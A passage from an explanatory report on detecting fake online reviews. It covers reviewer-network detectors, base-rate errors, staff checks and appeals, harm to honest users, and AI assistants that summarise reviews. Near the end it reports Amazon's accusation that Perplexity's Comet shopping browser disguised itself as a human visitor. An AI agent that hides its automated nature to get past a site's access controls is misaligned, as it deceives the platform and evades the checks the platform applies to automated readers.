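Looking at many accounts together provides more evidence. Sellers who buy reviews often recruit from the same pool of people, so their products end up with overlapping sets of reviewers. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Fake Reviewer Groups in Dynamic Networks*, look for such groups by treating reviewers and products as points in a network, with a link for every review. One of their measures is the diversity of a point's neighbours, for which they use entropy:

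*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

In the simplest version, *p* is the share of a product's reviewers who are of a given type. If all are of one type, such as people who have posted only once, *H* is 0. With four equally common types, *H* is 1.39. An unusually low value may mean that someone recruited the reviewers. The researchers also use PageRank, the method behind TextRank, so that a closed ring of accounts cannot make a product's reviewers look more varied than they are.

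The program then trains a graph neural network, which gives every reviewer and product a vector and repeatedly updates it using the vectors of its neighbours. After two rounds, a reviewer's vector contains information about the products they reviewed and those products' other reviewers. The network also uses the time each review appeared and gives more weight to neighbours that already look suspicious. An account with one ordinary review can stand out because of its connections.

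The weakness is that honest people have connections too. Fans of an obscure author or regulars at a village pub may review the same few things and look like a group. A new product may have too few links to form a pattern.

### How well recent detectors work

Three detectors from 2026 combine several of these kinds of evidence. The newest, *TH-GNN* (Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur, 2026), looks for fake accounts. Only one of them, JARVIS, has run on a live platform.

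| Detector | Published | Type of test | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| JARVIS (Lu and colleagues) | February 2026 | Recorded reviews, then live on JD.com | Precision 0.988 and recall 0.901 on recorded reviews; 27% more fakes found live |
| Reviewer-group detector (Zhang and colleagues) | March 2026 | Recorded data from Amazon and Xiaohongshu | Accuracy 89.8% and 88.3% |
| TH-GNN (Swarup and colleagues) | August 2026 | Simulated attacks on four public data sets | Mean F1 0.870 |

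JARVIS starts with the 25 similar reviews and adds the accounts, devices, internet addresses and products connected to them. It gives all this to a language model, which writes an explanation and a risk score. The system acts automatically on high-risk reviews and sends medium-risk ones to staff. Lu and colleagues collected 300,000 recorded reviews and tested JARVIS on a portion they had set aside. Its precision was 0.988, compared with 0.953 for JD.com's existing system, and its recall was 0.901, compared with 0.830. Gambetti and Han's text detector, which Lu and colleagues retrained on the same data, caught only 65% of the fakes. JARVIS lost more accuracy without the accounts and devices than without the similar reviews, which supports the view that behaviour is better evidence than text.

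The live test is the most useful result. JD.com adds more than 1.5 million reviews a day to the JARVIS database and runs the full check when other statistics look unusual or staff request it. Compared with the old system, JARVIS increased the "recall volume" (apparently the number of fakes found) by 27% and cut the time staff spent on each check by 75%. Nobody knows how many fakes were on the site, so the share JARVIS caught is unknown. Lu and colleagues also don't explain how they decided which of the 300,000 recorded reviews were fake. If the labels came partly from the old system or from staff using similar clues, the scores would overstate how well JARVIS finds fakes that nobody had suspected.

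Zhang and colleagues' results are harder to rely on. Their Amazon results, including the 89.8% accuracy, are identical on all four measures to those for products with more than 200 reviews, and the same is true of their results for Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform. On Amazon products with fewer than 50 reviews, accuracy was 74.5%, and a much simpler graph network had a slightly higher F1 score (0.730 against 0.724), although they present their method as especially suited to new products. The Xiaohongshu data contain no product reviews, because the researchers treated videos as products and the people who liked or commented on them as reviewers. The researchers do not explain how the fake labels in either dataset were produced.

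More encouragingly, a version trained on Amazon data reached 82.4% accuracy on Yelp without further training, and 85.2% after training on 5% of the labelled Yelp data. Patterns of behaviour seem to carry over fairly well between these two English-language sites.

### The simulated attacks on TH-GNN

Swarup and colleagues added fake accounts to public collections of film ratings, Amazon reviews and Yelp reviews. In the hardest of the five attacks, a language model wrote each account's reviews and gave matching ratings. TH-GNN combines a graph neural network with the text of the reviews and the time between an account's posts.

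The researchers report F1, which combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 combines precision and recall but stays closer to the lower of the two, so a detector with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 has an F1 of 0.72, below their average of 0.75. The detector TH-GNN had a mean F1 of 0.870 over all the attacks and 0.825 on the accounts written by a language model, where a detector that used only text scored 0.716. When fake accounts were added at a rate of 1%, removing the timing information lowered F1 by 5.1 points and removing the text lowered it by 3.3 points, although text mattered more against the language model's accounts.

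The researchers report that when 1% of accounts were fake, TH-GNN caught 89.6% of the fake accounts, wrongly flagged 4.1% of the genuine ones, and had an F1 of 0.872. These figures are inconsistent. Out of 100,000 accounts, TH-GNN would flag 896 correctly and 4,059 wrongly, which gives a precision of 18% and an F1 of about 0.30. The three reported figures would be consistent only if about a fifth of the tested accounts had been fake.

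For each type of attack, the false positive rate is also identical to three decimal places on all four data sets, even though these differ greatly in size and subject. It rises by exactly 0.3 points from each attack to the next. Real measurements would almost never be so regular. Swarup and colleagues link to their code, but until someone else reruns it, TH-GNN is weak evidence that a platform could catch such accounts. Even then, a simulation would show only how the detector handles attacks its designers thought of.

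### Why most flags can be wrong

The mismatch in TH-GNN's figures comes from the base rate, the share of all reviews or accounts that are fake. Its effect is large, as the example of a site with a million reviews shows:

| Share fake | Fakes caught | Genuine reviews flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 5% | 95,000 | 45,000 | 68% |
| 1% | 95% | 5% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
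| 10% | 60% | 40% | 60,000 | 360,000 | 14% |

The first two rows describe the same detector. The third describes one that correctly classifies 60% of fake reviews and 60% of honest ones, as the metadata detector would if its errors were evenly divided between the two. A site that deleted everything this detector flagged would remove six honest reviews for every fake one.

A detector that catches 95% of fake reviews can wrongly flag only about 0.56% of genuine ones if 95% of its flags are to be correct on a site where 10% of reviews are fake. On a site where 1% are fake, the limit falls to about 0.05%. JARVIS would also be less precise on a site with few fakes. If half of its test reviews were fake, the same error rates would give a precision of 90% on a site with 10% fakes and 45% on a site with 1%.

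*A Hybrid RAG Framework for Deceptive Review Detection* (Kostin, Díaz García and Gutiérrez-Batista, 2026) describes a detection system whose flags were less accurate in tests where fake reviews were rarer. The system first uses a RoBERTa classifier. If the classifier is unsure, the system looks up similar reviews among 768,683 labelled by Yelp's filter, and a language model decides. In a collection where about half the reviews were fake, 81% of the reviews it flagged were fake. In a collection of hotel reviews with about 10% fakes, the figure was only 35%.

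Judging by the scores, the hotel test contained 1,200 reviews, 132 of them fake. The system caught 44 fakes and wrongly flagged 81 genuine reviews. The classifier alone caught 81 fakes but wrongly flagged 299 genuine reviews. Labelling every review genuine would have been more accurate than either, at 89%. The smaller share of fake reviews can explain the whole fall in precision. With the error rates from the first collection and 11% of reviews fake, about 36% of the system's flags would have been right.

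Combining defences helps most here. Suppose the site in the first row of the table sends its 140,000 flagged reviews to a second check that has the same error rates but uses unrelated evidence. The second check confirms 90,250 fakes and only 2,250 genuine reviews, so almost 98% of the remaining flags are right. However, the site now misses 9,750 fakes instead of 5,000. In practice the gain is smaller, because the evidence is seldom unrelated. For example, a text detector and an account check may both flag a short first review from a new customer.

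### Investigation and appeal

Staff can consider evidence that software does not have, such as a complaint from a competitor or a journalist's findings. After Which? published its article on recovery scams, Trustpilot found that its automated checks had let through more fake reviews of the companies involved. It warned four of the firms and closed all the companies' profiles to new reviews.

However, platforms have limited staff to check reviews. Trustpilot has more than 200 specialists for complex cases, and if they divided 70 million reviews a year equally, each would have up to 350,000 to check. Even checking only the 140,000 flags in the example above would take 7,000 hours at three minutes each. A 75% saving, like the one at JD.com, would reduce this to 1,750 hours.

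JARVIS's explanations may save time because staff don't have to collect the evidence themselves. Lu and colleagues report that 96.4% of its analyses were both correct and persuasive. But staff may become too willing to accept a fluent explanation, so a platform should sometimes have them judge a case without seeing the explanation.

Appeals are the main protection for honest reviewers whose reviews are removed by mistake. To appeal, a reviewer has to know that the review is gone and roughly why. Platforms have a reason to keep explanations vague, since details would also help fraudsters, but someone accused of "suspicious activity" can hardly disprove it. It would be useful for platforms to publish the share of appeals that succeed alongside the number of removals, although this share would not measure the error rate exactly, because many people never appeal.

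### What mistakes cost honest people

When a platform wrongly removes a review, the reviewer has wasted time writing it and may not write another. The business loses a genuine recommendation or avoids a genuine complaint. Small businesses are affected most, because losing three reviews out of ten changes a rating far more than losing three out of a thousand. Even a 1% false positive rate on the 62 million reviews that Trustpilot kept in 2025 would have removed about 620,000 more reviews.

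Defences can also harm people who only read reviews. TechSpot's *Amazon blocked some shoppers from seeing reviews* (2026) describes customers whom Amazon mistook for bots copying its reviews. They could see only eight reviews per product and could not sort or filter them. To restore access, they had to ask Amazon and wait up to five business days for an answer.

One Amazon customer was researching a dehumidifier and liked to check the low ratings for possible faults. A support agent told him that he had broken the rules on extracting content, although he used no automated tools. Amazon approved his appeal several days later without explaining the problem. Another customer often compared competing products and read their reviews in depth. Amazon called the cases isolated and would not say how many customers it had affected. Its software may classify people who read that many reviews as bots,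 although they are the shoppers most likely to notice a fake.

The UK requires platforms to take reasonable steps against fake reviews, which gives them a reason to remove more reviews. They are under less pressure to count the honest reviews they remove by mistake. A platform can limit these mistakes by matching its response to the strength of the evidence. It might delete a suspicious review only if several kinds of evidence suggest it is fake, and otherwise leave it visible but exclude it from the average rating until someone has checked it.

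### Reviews that AI assistants read

Shoppers increasingly ask AI assistants what to buy, and the assistants may rely on reviews the shoppers never see. Business Quarter reports a study of 804,491 AI-generated answers about 1,926 brands, in which four AI platforms cited Trustpilot at least twice as often as any other review site. In a survey of 504 British consumers who rely on reviews, 88% of those who use AI to research purchases said they would trust an AI summary that drew on independent review platforms. The figure for Germany and Italy was 84%.

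Trustpilot commissioned this research and has an interest in the results. It sells businesses tools to help them show up in AI search (Trustpilot, 2026). *Trustpilot is embedding its reviews inside Shopify stores* (Dina, 2026) reports that clicks from AI had risen by 1,490%, to about 16 times their earlier number. These clicks could still be a small share of the total, but the increase is clear enough, and it gives sellers another reason to buy fake reviews.

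A fake review can have more influence through an assistant than on a review page. Suppose a kettle has six honest reviews averaging 3.0 stars, and its seller adds four five-star fakes. The average rises to 3.8, above a rival's honest 3.5. A shopper who looks at both pages may notice that the praise is vague or that the reviewers are new. An assistant that recommends only the higher-rated kettle gives the seller the full benefit of the fakes and may repeat the recommendation to thousands of people.

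An assistant could also read more carefully than most shoppers, by going through every review, giving verified ones more weight and pointing out sudden changes in ratings. But the chatbots that Meng and colleagues tested were no better than people at recognising generated reviews, and an outside assistant cannot see the device and account records that platforms use. It therefore relies on the platform to remove fakes beforehand or to share its suspicions in a form that software can read, such as a warning on a business's profile.

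Platforms disagree about whether to let AI assistants access their sites. Trustpilot wants assistants to cite its reviews. Amazon accused the AI company Perplexity of disguising its shopping browser, Comet, as a human visitor, and won a preliminary injunction that blocks Comet from the site. Amazon has not said whether that dispute had anything to do with the limits on its own customers, but the two problems are related because, as more shoppers use software to read reviews for them, platforms that block automated readers will block more of their customers.
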